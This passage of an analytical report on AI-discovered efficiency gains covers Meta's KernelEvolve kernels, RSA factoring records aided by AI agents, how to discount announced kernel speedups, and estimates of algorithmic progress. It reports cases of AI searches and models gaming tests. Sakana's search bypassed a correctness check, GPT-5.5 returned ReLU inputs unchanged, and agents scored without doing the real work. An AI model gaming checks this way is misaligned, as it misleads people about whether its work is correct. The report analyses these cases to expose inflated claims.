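*KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper by the same team, reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times for individual kernels. How large such figures are depends on the baseline, as its example of a one-dimensional convolution shows. This operation slides a small window along a record of a user's actions and combines the values inside it. PyTorch, the standard software for writing AI models, runs five kernels for this, three of which only rearrange data. Engineers already knew a faster way, treating the record as an image one pixel high and using the well-tuned routines for images. KernelEvolve's version needs two kernels and avoids most of the rearranging.

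| Chip | Speedup over the direct method | Speedup over the known faster method |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

Nearly all of the 2.54-fold speedup on the MI350 disappears when the baseline is the method a skilled engineer would have used. The gain is largest on Meta's own chip, for which programmers have had less time to write good software.

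The kernel is also specialized for the sizes that Meta's models use. On a much larger, randomly chosen size, it took twice as long as the known faster method. Meta therefore checks the size of each input and uses the older kernels where they are faster.

Another KernelEvolve kernel, which sorts numbers such as ages into ranges, has a worse growth rate than the method it replaced. The standard method, binary search, compares a number with the middle border, discards half of the borders and repeats, so the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of borders. KernelEvolve's kernel compares each number with every border. With only three to ten borders, this is faster because the chip can make the same comparison for many numbers at once, without branches. Together with other changes, this approach made the operation 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast as PyTorch's version on MTIA v3.

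Some kernels are valuable because Meta's MTIA chips had no working version before. If even one step in preparing the data can't run on an MTIA chip, Meta may have to do the preparation on separate servers, which in one model raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A new kernel can make those servers unnecessary, even if the operation involves little arithmetic.

KernelEvolve is part of a larger project in which AI agents also run experiments on the advertising models. According to Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), these experiments doubled the average accuracy of six models over a baseline. That may be worth more to Meta than faster kernels, but it improves the product rather than saving computation.

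### The RSA records of September 2026

AI agents have also helped people complete calculations that nobody had publicly completed before. RSA encryption relies on large numbers that are the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the encrypted messages. In 1991, the company RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. On September 19, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* and credited the work to "Claude" as well.

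Reports disagreed about whether AI played a part in Lu's record. Lu works at Cognition, which develops an AI coding agent called Devin. *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall), written the next day, said that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but noted conflicting reports about Devin. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo), a Slovak-language report, credits GPUs and AI agents with helping to set the record.

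AI's role in the second record is clearer. Weis, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the computation at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's account, adds that the job used up to 2,048 GPUs when they were otherwise idle. Renting 30 GPU-years at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $500,000, but using idle machines cost Anthropic far less.

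The software uses the number field sieve, the best known method for numbers of this size. Its running time for a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Moving the program to GPUs leaves this growth rate unchanged. The formula gives these approximate costs relative to the 2020 record:

| Length of the number | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| 829 bits (2020 record) | 1 |
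| 862 bits (September 3, 2026) | 2.6 |
| 896 bits (September 19, 2026) | 7 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion |

Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, gave Hall a similar estimate of about three times for the 862-bit number. On the same hardware, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as long as Weis's, or 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 GPUs could do that in about a month, which supports Weis's conclusion that 1,024-bit keys are no longer safe from owners of large GPU fleets. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these factoring records, describes them as "faster engineering, not a math break". The 2,048-bit keys in common use are still far too large to break.

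People had already begun to move this work to GPUs. In the 2010s, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* described a GPU program for one step of the number field sieve, with which one graphics card could serve 3 to 10 ordinary processors. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs an older factoring method entirely on GPUs and has factored a 155-digit number in about 700 GPU-hours. Specialists could therefore have written Weis's program without AI. Claude seems to have provided the labor of adapting a large, complicated program, a task nobody had made a priority.

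*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a November result in which agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. This suggests that the attacks themselves improved, and not only the hardware that runs them.

### What the successes have in common

In nearly all of these cases, a computer could score a candidate quickly and reliably. It could time a kernel in seconds, replay a data center's workload in a simulator, or check the factors of an RSA number with one multiplication. The search also started from working software, so even a small improvement was immediately useful.

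Small improvements are valuable when companies use them at large scale. Google uses its scheduling rule in every data center it runs, and Meta's kernels handle trillions of requests a day.

The gains were generally smaller where experts had done more work beforehand. For forecasts of AI progress, Gemini's 1% is probably a better guide than Klarna's doubling to what one such discovery saves in training a leading model, because the programs that train those models are among the most heavily tuned in the world. Meta's 60% shows that large gains are still possible in models that already use the standard optimization tools, at least when a search can improve many of their kernels.

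The discoveries that attracted the most attention as mathematics also haven't produced gains in deployment. Novikov and colleagues report no practical use of AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication formula, although they announced it together with the Gemini kernel.

### Failed searches, search costs and what engineers would have found

Companies announce the searches that worked but rarely say how many failed. Novikov and colleagues give a success rate only for mathematics. Of more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Google has not published a similar figure for kernels, scheduling or chip design.

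The KernelEvolve paper reports failures more openly. It follows the search for six basic PyTorch operations over 50 steps. Four of the new kernels ended up faster than PyTorch's. The kernel for adding two arrays improved during the search but still ran at only 0.70 times the speed of PyTorch's. For two other operations, speed stayed close to PyTorch's throughout, probably because there was little left to gain. The best kernel was three times as fast as PyTorch's, so a company that published only that result would overstate the typical gain.

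The cost of failed searches can change whether the effort pays off. Suppose a company runs 100 searches at $20,000 each, and five of them find improvements worth $300,000 a year each. The company has spent $2 million to save $1.5 million a year, so it needs 16 months to earn the money back. Counting only the five successful searches would put the cost at $100,000.

Searches vary widely in how much money and expert time they take. KernelEvolve's convolution kernel took 300 steps. If each step cost $5 for the language model and the tests, the total would be $1,500, much less than the cost of the two to eight weeks of expert work that Meta estimates for tuning a kernel by hand. Searches can take far more expert time when people have to work out what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians using AlphaEvolve spent "significant effort over many months" finding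 goals and constraints that led to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that engineering searches need expert guidance too.

The software is becoming easier to get. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free alternative to AlphaEvolve that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. More companies can therefore run such searches, including companies with no reason to publish their failures.

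The hardest quantity to estimate is what engineers would have achieved without the AI system. Suppose a new kernel saves $100,000 a month for 15 months, or $1.5 million in total. Meta says a new generation of chips arrives and makes old kernels obsolete in 12 to 18 months, so 15 months is a realistic lifetime. If an engineer would have found an equally good kernel six weeks later, the AI system saved $150,000 plus six weeks of the engineer's time. If nobody would have worked on the kernel, the AI system saved the full $1.5 million.

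Many of KernelEvolve's improvements would probably never have been made otherwise, because Meta needs thousands of different kernels and doesn't have enough specialists to tune them all. But experts constantly work on the main kernels for training a leading model, and they would probably have found some of the same savings within weeks or months.

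## How should an announced speedup be checked and discounted?

Google and Meta measured their gains in systems already in use. Most announcements come earlier, when a new program has only beaten another program in a test, so their claimed speedups need a larger discount. In one set of tests in 2026, kernels from the better AI agents ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as production kernels when researchers timed them on their own. But complete models that used these kernels ran at most 1.25 times as fast on average.

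Amdahl's law explains part of this loss, because a kernel takes up only part of a job's time. Much of the rest comes from how people measure speedups. An announcement often gives enough detail, such as the baseline and the inputs tested, to estimate the effect of these measurement choices.

### Tests that reward the wrong thing

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an automated search that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outsiders could not confirm the speedups. Within days, Sakana acknowledged that the search had exploited a flaw in the evaluator that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and the company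 promised to revise its results.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter, covered the episode and still forecast that at least one widely used CUDA kernel would come from AI-driven optimization by the end of 2025. It also forecast that such gains would compound as better systems designed better kernels. These forecasts didn't depend on Sakana's figures, but anyone who used a 10x or 100x speedup to estimate the rate of compounding would have greatly overestimated it.

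Sakana had tested its system on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a model receives PyTorch code and has to write a faster kernel. When *KernelBench* (2025) introduced the tasks, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of them on average. In Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised search on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. After they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average was 1.49x, so the time saved fell from 68% to 33%. On their own stricter set of tests, the best kernels reached a speedup of about 2.5x. Gains were smaller for the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust a model's weights.

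Some shortcuts are very simple. One KernelBench task is to implement ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The original test used only numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel could pass by returning its input unchanged. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written such a kernel, with a measured speedup of 374 times. They added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the test with −1 caught most of the faulty kernels.

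Later benchmarks have tried to close these gaps. *D2K-Bench* (2026) lists a dozen successors to KernelBench, some with hidden tests and others with tasks from production software. The problem hasn't gone away, though. Nvidia's benchmark SOL-ExecBench compares kernels with the fastest speed the hardware would allow. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that Nvidia's researchers rejected 14.5% of their own agents' submissions to it for scoring without doing the real work.

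A search can also overstate its gains without any cheating, because it picks the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally fast and each timing has a random error of about 3%. The one with the best timing will look about 10% faster than the average. *KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) reduces this problem by timing promising candidates again with more repetitions. For an announced result, the safest figure comes from a timing that played no part in choosing the winner.

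### What is the new program faster than?

KernelBench originally timed PyTorch with one of its standard accelerations turned off. With one line of code, a programmer can let PyTorch round 32-bit numbers slightly so that it can use the GPU's special matrix units, called tensor cores. This makes some matrix products up to eight times as fast, so a model could get a large "speedup" by turning on the same acceleration in its own kernel.

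Zhang and colleagues turned it on for PyTorch too. This change and the hidden tests together lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the six other models did better. On tasks that combine several operations, the new baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85.

GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 0.88, but they beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and a user could keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the combined tasks by merging several operations into one kernel, which avoids sending intermediate results through memory. But the baseline ran each operation separately, and torch.compile can often merge them automatically, so the gain over torch.compile would be smaller.

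The models also had only five attempts per task and could not test and revise their kernels. Agents that can test and revise perform much better. Qu and colleagues, at Amazon, ran more than a thousand Claude agents at once, and by November 11, 2026, the agents' kernels led three of SOL-ExecBench's public leaderboards. On the 209 problems those leaderboards cover, the kernels averaged 4.40 times the speed of Nvidia's optimized PyTorch baseline.

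Even for the leading agents, the size of the speedup depends heavily on the comparison:

| System | Speedup over a weaker baseline | Speedup over a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CompoundingKernel (Amazon) | 11.2 over torch.compile | 4.47 over Nvidia's baseline |
| KernelAgent (PyTorch team) | 2.02 over its own earlier kernels | 1.56 over torch.compile |
| KernelBrain (Microsoft), best cases | 6.72 over PyTorch | 1.4 over KernelAgent |

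Qu and colleagues explain why they report speedups of both 4.47 and 11.2 for the same kernels. Nvidia's baseline is about 2.11 times as fast as torch.compile, and the team's chips ran at a higher clock speed than the benchmark's, which accounts for another factor of 1.19. Multiplying 4.47 by both factors gives 11.2. The KernelAgent figures come from *KernelAgent*, a post on PyTorch's blog. KernelBrain's speedup of 6.72 is its best result on six kernels, and on two of the others it was no faster than PyTorch.

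A reader can make the same correction for other announcements. If a new program is *a* times as fast as a weak baseline, and the best existing program is *b* times as fast as that baseline, the useful speedup is *a*/*b*. For some announcements *b* is unknown. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 2.10 times and a maximum of 14.3 times, but both are relative to kernels from OpenEvolve, a free system modeled on AlphaEvolve. These figures are good evidence that its search works better than OpenEvolve's, but a company can't use them to work out how much faster its current software would run. A separate result on a public kernel-writing task is more informative because the new kernel beat the best human-written one.

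### Other sizes, other chips and lower accuracy

Engineers often make a program faster by specializing it for particular input sizes, which is legitimate if people use those sizes. *KernelArc* (2026) tests an agent on one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix product on one type of GPU, and is clearer than most announcements about how narrow its test is, calling it "a deliberately favorable boundary case".

Gallego (2026), in *Metal-Sci*, measured what happens at other sizes. Three AI models improved ten scientific programs on an Apple M1 Pro chip. During the search, the evaluator timed each candidate at three input sizes. Gallego then ran the best one at a fourth size that the models had not seen. Some of the results were:

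| Program and model | Speedup at the three search sizes | Speedup at the new size |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Random sampling, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | wrong answers |
| Random sampling, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| Plasma simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.89 | 2.91 |
| Many-body simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.83 | 1.24 |

The speedups at the search sizes did not show which gains would hold at the new size. Two of the sampling programs had almost the same speedup at the search sizes, but at the new size one gave wrong answers and the other had an even larger speedup. All these speedups are measured against a simple starting program, so they are also larger than they would be against expert code. The many-body programs still reached only about 2% of the chip's peak speed at the new size.

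To calculate the overall speedup for a mixed workload, we have to add up the times. Suppose a program spends half its time on Fourier transforms that become 2.95 times as fast and half on larger ones that run at 0.23 times the old speed. The new time is 0.5/2.95 + 0.5/0.23 = 2.34 times the old one, so the program takes more than twice as long. If it switches back to the old code for the large transforms, the time falls to 0.5/2.95 + 0.5 = 0.67, a saving of 33%. Averaging the two speedups would give 1.59, which is wrong in both cases.

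Most of these studies also tested only one type of chip, but a program that saves time on one chip can lose time on another, as a Strassen-type program did on Nvidia's H20 and H100. Even two machines with the same chip can differ. One of Qu and colleagues' fastest kernels compiled in time on their own machines, but its first three submissions exceeded the benchmark's five-minute compile limit and failed. On Gallego's machine, heat and leftover data in fast memory could shift the result for a single size by tens of percentage points from one session to the next.

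Lower accuracy is harder to notice, because a benchmark usually accepts any answer within a fixed tolerance. In one of Qu and colleagues' searches, the fastest early kernel used 16-bit arithmetic for part of a 32-bit calculation. It passed the official tests with a speedup of 5.73, but its rounding errors grew with the length of the sums, and it failed at some other sizes. A corrected version had a speedup of 4.17. In another case, a kernel with a speedup of 1.62 produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format when the inputs were extreme, and its replacement ran at about half the baseline's speed.

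Higher memory use can also cancel a gain. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch. If the extra memory forces a service to handle fewer requests at once, the service may lose more than the faster kernel saves.

### What do the search loops change?

When an automated search reports a better score, it may have found a new algorithm or just better settings for an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recording 121 runs of four search systems on mathematical constructions and programming-contest problems, with 100 steps per run.

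The most common change was to adjust numerical constants, such as the number of attempts a program makes before it gives up. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise its score. In the median run, about 30% of the lines a model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much tuning alone could do. They took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs, kept their structure fixed, and used a standard optimization method to adjust the constants, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. In one case, the search had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886.

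The usual comparison of the final program with the starting program therefore overstates how much the later steps of a search contribute. It would be fairer to tune the existing program with a standard tool first, and count only the gain beyond that. The same proportions may not hold for kernels, which the study didn't cover, or for much longer searches. But AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's kernel was also a better choice of settings, for dividing up the work.

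The contest problems had private tests as well as the public ones that guided the search. Two of the four systems did worse on the private tests for at least 30% of the problems they attempted, although their public scores had improved. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while another lost 1,610.

Long searches can still find better kernels, but with diminishing returns. In Qu and colleagues' work, the first 2% of candidates accounted for 81% of the total improvement in score. A company that only wants to save money could stop much earlier than a team competing for first place.

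### From a faster kernel to a faster model

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the tests with complete models. Five AI agents tried to improve operations from 11 models, including language models, image generators and a protein-structure model. The agents had to beat the kernels that production software already uses, so weak baselines were not a problem. The researchers timed each new kernel separately, then ran the models with the new kernels in place.

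Of 110 attempts to run a model with an agent's full set of winning kernels, only 22 worked correctly without changes. Most of the known failures came from conflicts with other software or from input sizes that the separate tests had not covered. Some kernels passed every separate test but ruined the model's output, such as an image generator that produced only textures. Oliaro and colleagues removed the kernels that caused failures and tried again:

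| Agent | Speedup of model layers, timed separately | Models that then ran correctly | Speedup of those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48 | 7 of 11 | 1.15 |
| Claude Code | 4.74 | 6 of 11 | 1.09 |
| KDA | 3.05 | 11 of 11 | 1.13 |
| Codex | 2.92 | 5 of 11 | 0.96 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97 | 9 of 11 | 0.98 |

When AKO built its larger kernels on top of its own smaller ones, the models' average speedup rose to 1.25, the best result in the study. The gains differed greatly between models. An object detector became up to 2.2 times as fast and the protein model 1.7 times, but language-model services stayed within 6% of their previous speed.

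Part of the difference between the columns arises because benchmarks usually average speedups with the geometric mean, which gives every task equal weight. Suppose one operation takes 1% of a model's time and becomes 10 times as fast, while another takes 99% and doesn't change. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 3.16, but the model's new time is 0.99 + 0.01/10 = 0.991 of the old one, a speedup of only 1.009.

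The ranking also changed between single layers and complete models. Claude Code produced faster layers than KDA, but nearly half of its complete models failed. KDA uses the same Claude model with additional planning and review steps, so its better results in complete models came from those steps, not from a more capable model. Developers can copy such steps fairly easily, so the failure rate may fall quickly.

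Kernels can probably still be made much faster. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six leading coding agents on 30 operations taken from records of a working GPU cluster. The agents' kernels reached at most about 10% of the speed the hardware allows, mainly because the agents lacked specialist knowledge. In a case study, an agent with access to experts' notes and example kernels matched or beat hand-tuned production code. Qu and colleagues, whose kernels are among the fastest so far, have not yet tested them in a language-model service. They expect a smaller gain there, because such services already use well-tuned kernels.

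### Estimating the value of one discovery

A reader can combine these checks in one formula:

expected saving = p × f × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is the speedup on the real workload, f is the share of the total cost that the speedup affects, and p is the chance that the gain holds up and somebody adopts it. The expression f × (1 − 1/s) is Amdahl's law written as the share of the total cost saved.

The estimate of s is the announced speedup, corrected for any weakness in the baseline and weighted by the time the job spends on each input size. The share f has to come from measurements of the job's running time, not from operation counts.

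The value of p depends on whether anybody has tried the new code in the full system. If it already runs in production, p is 1. Oliaro and colleagues' result of 22 out of 110 suggests about 0.2 for a whole set of untested kernels that nobody will repair. A single kernel has a better chance, because a set fails if any kernel in it fails. If 20 kernels each had a 92% chance of working, and the failures were independent, all 20 would work only 19% of the time. Adoption also depends on whether engineers trust the kernel and have time to install it.

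The same doubt should count only once, so if we have already reduced s because the baseline was weak, we shouldn't lower p for that reason too. When s is uncertain, we need to average the savings, not the speedups. Suppose a program is equally likely to have a speedup of 3 or 1 (no change). The average speedup is 2, which would suggest a saving of 50%. But the possible savings are 67% and 0%, so the average saving is 33%.

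The formula gives these results for three cases:

| Discovery | s | f | p | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactic algorithm | 1 | any | any | 0 |
| 48 block multiplications instead of 49 | at most 1.021 | 1 | 1 | at most 2% of the multiplication work |
| Invented kernel | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2% of the job |

For a galactic algorithm, s is 1 because users would keep the old method.

AlphaEvolve's formula for 4-by-4 matrices can save at most 2% compared with two levels of Strassen's method. If matrix products made up 60% of a job's computation, the formula would save at most 1.2% of the total. The table also assumes that everyone who could use the formula does. With a 10% chance of adoption, the expected saving would be at most 0.12%.

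An announcement might describe the invented kernel as "25% faster". The operation then takes 20% less time, since 1 − 1/1.25 is 0.2. The operation accounts for a fifth of the job's running time, so the whole job takes 4% less time. With an even chance of success, the expected saving is 2%.

In the formula, raising s from 1.25 to 2.5 triples the saving on the operation, from 20% to 60%, but raising it from 10 to 100 only increases the saving from 90% to 99%. For very large claims like Sakana's, it therefore matters much less whether the speedup is 10x or 100x than whether it is real and how much of the bill it affects.

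To turn the expected saving into money, we also have to subtract costs and allow for what engineers would have found anyway:

net value = yearly cost of the job × expected saving × years of head start − search cost − upkeep

The saving from a kernel counts only until engineers would have found an equally good program or new hardware makes the kernel obsolete, whichever comes first. If the job costs $10 million a year, the invented kernel's expected saving is $200,000 a year. If an engineer would have matched it after six months, only $100,000 of that counts. Subtracting $30,000 for the search, including a share of the failed searches, and $20,000 for testing and maintenance leaves $50,000.

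Search costs vary widely. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve system made a program for a 2025 programming contest about 10 times as fast after 320 trials, which cost around $60. The five agents in Oliaro and colleagues' study worked for a total of 6,900 hours and processed 42 billion tokens. The language models alone would cost $42,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

Upkeep can also take a lot of work. Qu and colleagues report kernels with a median length of about 7,000 lines, and say that agents write them faster than people could check them. Somebody has to retest such a kernel whenever the surrounding software changes. The production software that Oliaro and colleagues used as their baseline changes often, and for the median model, results shifted by 1–9% in four months. A 5% advantage could disappear in that time without any fault in the new kernel.

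### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that people will do the same amount of work as before at a lower cost. If the cost falls far enough, they may also find new uses. Suppose a calculation costs $1 and people run it a million times a year. A new algorithm lowers the cost to 10 cents, and they now run it five million times a year. The formula gives a saving of $900,000 on the original million runs. The other four million must each be worth between 10 cents and $1, since people didn't run them at the old price. If their values are spread evenly over that range, their average net benefit is 45 cents, for a total of $1.8 million, twice the saving from the formula.

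This effect is negligible for small improvements. If the cost falls by 2% and people run the calculation 2% more often, the saving on the original runs is $20,000, and the new runs add about $200.

An idea can also be valuable because it leads to a better one. In one of Qu and colleagues' searches, the best kernel had a speedup of 9.71 when an agent rewrote its attention step for newer hardware features. The new version reached only 1.52, so the formula would have given it no value. Two revisions later, the design set a new record of 13.97, and its descendants eventually reached 27.36. The best kernel that did not descend from the rewrite reached 24.87, so the rewrite made the final result about 10% faster. This happens fairly often, as 75 of the 235 best kernels had an ancestor that was at least 10% slower than the search's best at the time.

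For theoretical results, such benefits are much harder to predict. A forecaster can add a separate term for them, equal to the chance that an idea leads to a useful program times that program's value. As with any other discovery, that value should include only the gain over what people would have found without the idea. This term can be larger than the direct saving, but a forecaster who includes it should say so, because there is usually little evidence for the number.

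Finally, s depends on the chips that exist now, and manufacturers can design new ones around an algorithm. Rounding 32-bit numbers before multiplying them saves little time on ordinary arithmetic units, but it makes the multiplication up to eight times as fast on Nvidia's tensor cores. To estimate the value of a redesigned chip, we would have to calculate s for that chip and subtract the cost of developing it. Even on a chip where the extra additions and memory traffic took no time, one level of Strassen's method could make matrix products at most 1.14 times as fast.

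## Where do efficiency gains in AI come from, and can automated search find them?

A faster kernel finishes the same calculation sooner. AI developers can also save computation by changing what they calculate, and this has brought much larger gains. Efficiency gains in AI come from three sources:

- Execution gains come from running the same computation faster, for example with better kernels, better scheduling or a Strassen-type method.
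- Learning gains come from models that learn more from the same amount of computation. They may have a better architecture (the layout of the network), a better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model during training) or better training data.
- Post-training gains come from getting more out of a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers reward the model for good answers (reinforcement learning), give it tools, or let it reason at length before it answers.

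Nearly all the AI-found programs that companies have put into use bring execution gains. Gains of this kind are the easiest to test, but they also have the lowest upper limit.

### How much can better kernels add?

Suppose a training run uses 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic speed. Perfect kernels and scheduling could raise this to 100% at most, which would make the run 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. The practical limit is lower, because chips also have to exchange data and wait for one another. If the highest achievable figure were 70%, the run could become at most 1.75 times as fast.

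Two changes can raise this ceiling. One level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the block multiplications, which would raise the ceiling from 2.5 to 2.86 if the extra additions took no time. Using less precise numbers can raise it more, since many chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. But rounding affects what the model learns, so a developer has to test the trained model as well as the speed.

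In text generation, memory bandwidth usually sets the limit instead. If a service uses 60% of the available bandwidth, better kernels can make it at most 1.67 times as fast, unless they also reduce the data it moves.

Execution gains don't appear in the usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, defines better software as software that needs less training compute to reach the same capabilities. Researchers normally measure that compute by counting operations, and a faster kernel doesn't change the count because it performs the same operations in less time.

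We can still compare one-time gains with yearly progress. The highest estimate below is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a one-time execution gain of 2.5 times equals six months of progress, and AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training equals about two days.

### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put old and new models on one scale. This is difficult because a test that challenges one generation is often too easy for the next. They assumed that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, related by

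score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α is how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gave a capability for every model, so even models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared.

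The researchers could then estimate how much less training computation later models needed to reach the same capability. If the computation needed falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations this year will take about 1.7 × 10^24 next year.

A single number can't fully describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The estimate also depends on how much computation each model used, which companies often keep secret. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If analysts overestimate a recent model's computation by a factor of three, they understate its efficiency by the same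 factor.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments.

Most earlier estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency were lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found a 44-fold gain in image classification from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7 times a year. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of roughly three to four each year. One estimate is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and another uses prices instead of operation counts.

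### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the progress in pretraining came from a few ideas whose benefit grew as training runs became larger, rather than from the steady stream of new ideas that these rates seem to describe.

Researchers usually measure an efficiency improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the computation the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the computation the new method needs. If the old method needs 3 × 10^20 operations and the new one needs 10^20, the gain is 3x. The gain is about the same at every scale for some changes but not for others.

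The largest example is the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes experiments in which the Transformer gave an efficiency gain over its predecessor, the LSTM, of about 6x in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28x at 10^17. These figures imply that the gain grows roughly as the cube root of the computation. Extending the trend to the scale at which Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives about 91x.

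A second example is the rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study recommended more data than an earlier rule had. The two rules work about equally well at 10^20 operations, but the newer one improves efficiency by 10x or more at the scale of leading models.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or about 3.5-fold a year, given how much training runs actually grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

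Most of the 155-fold gain also came from the Transformer. Interpolating between the figures above puts the Transformer's gain at roughly 60x at 10^18 operations. Everything else therefore contributed about 2.6x over eight years, or 12% a year, which is close to the rate at which software for well-studied planning problems has improved.

The gains from small improvements also overlapped. A set of changes that modernized the original Transformer would have improved efficiency by 3.5x if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they improved it by only 1.3x.

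The low figures may leave out some important ideas. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists techniques in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including new optimizers and a compressed form of attention. Gundlach and colleagues also credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a constant gain of 2x. Forethought cites two other studies, one that put the gain at 7x for 10^22 operations and another that put it at 20x for 10^20. Both found that the gain grows with scale.

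An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), concluded instead that better algorithms had a negligible effect on how quickly models improve with scale. It fitted curves to results from many published models, which differ in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with and without particular changes, which gives stronger evidence about the effects of those changes.

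Matrix multiplication algorithms with better exponents have had little practical value, because nobody multiplies matrices large enough to pass the crossover size, above which these algorithms are faster than the standard ones. The largest AI training runs, however, have grown by a factor of millions since 2017, so training methods that scale better have passed their crossover sizes, and their advantage has kept growing.

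Growth in scale also makes progress harder to measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a company measuring its own progress. In 2026 the company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match that model, so the gain is 3.3x. But if the company uses the new methods in a run of 10^25 operations, the amount used to train its 2025 model, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5x. Growing compute inflates one year's measured progress only moderately on these numbers, but it inflates an eight-year comparison much more.

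### OpenAI's pretraining record

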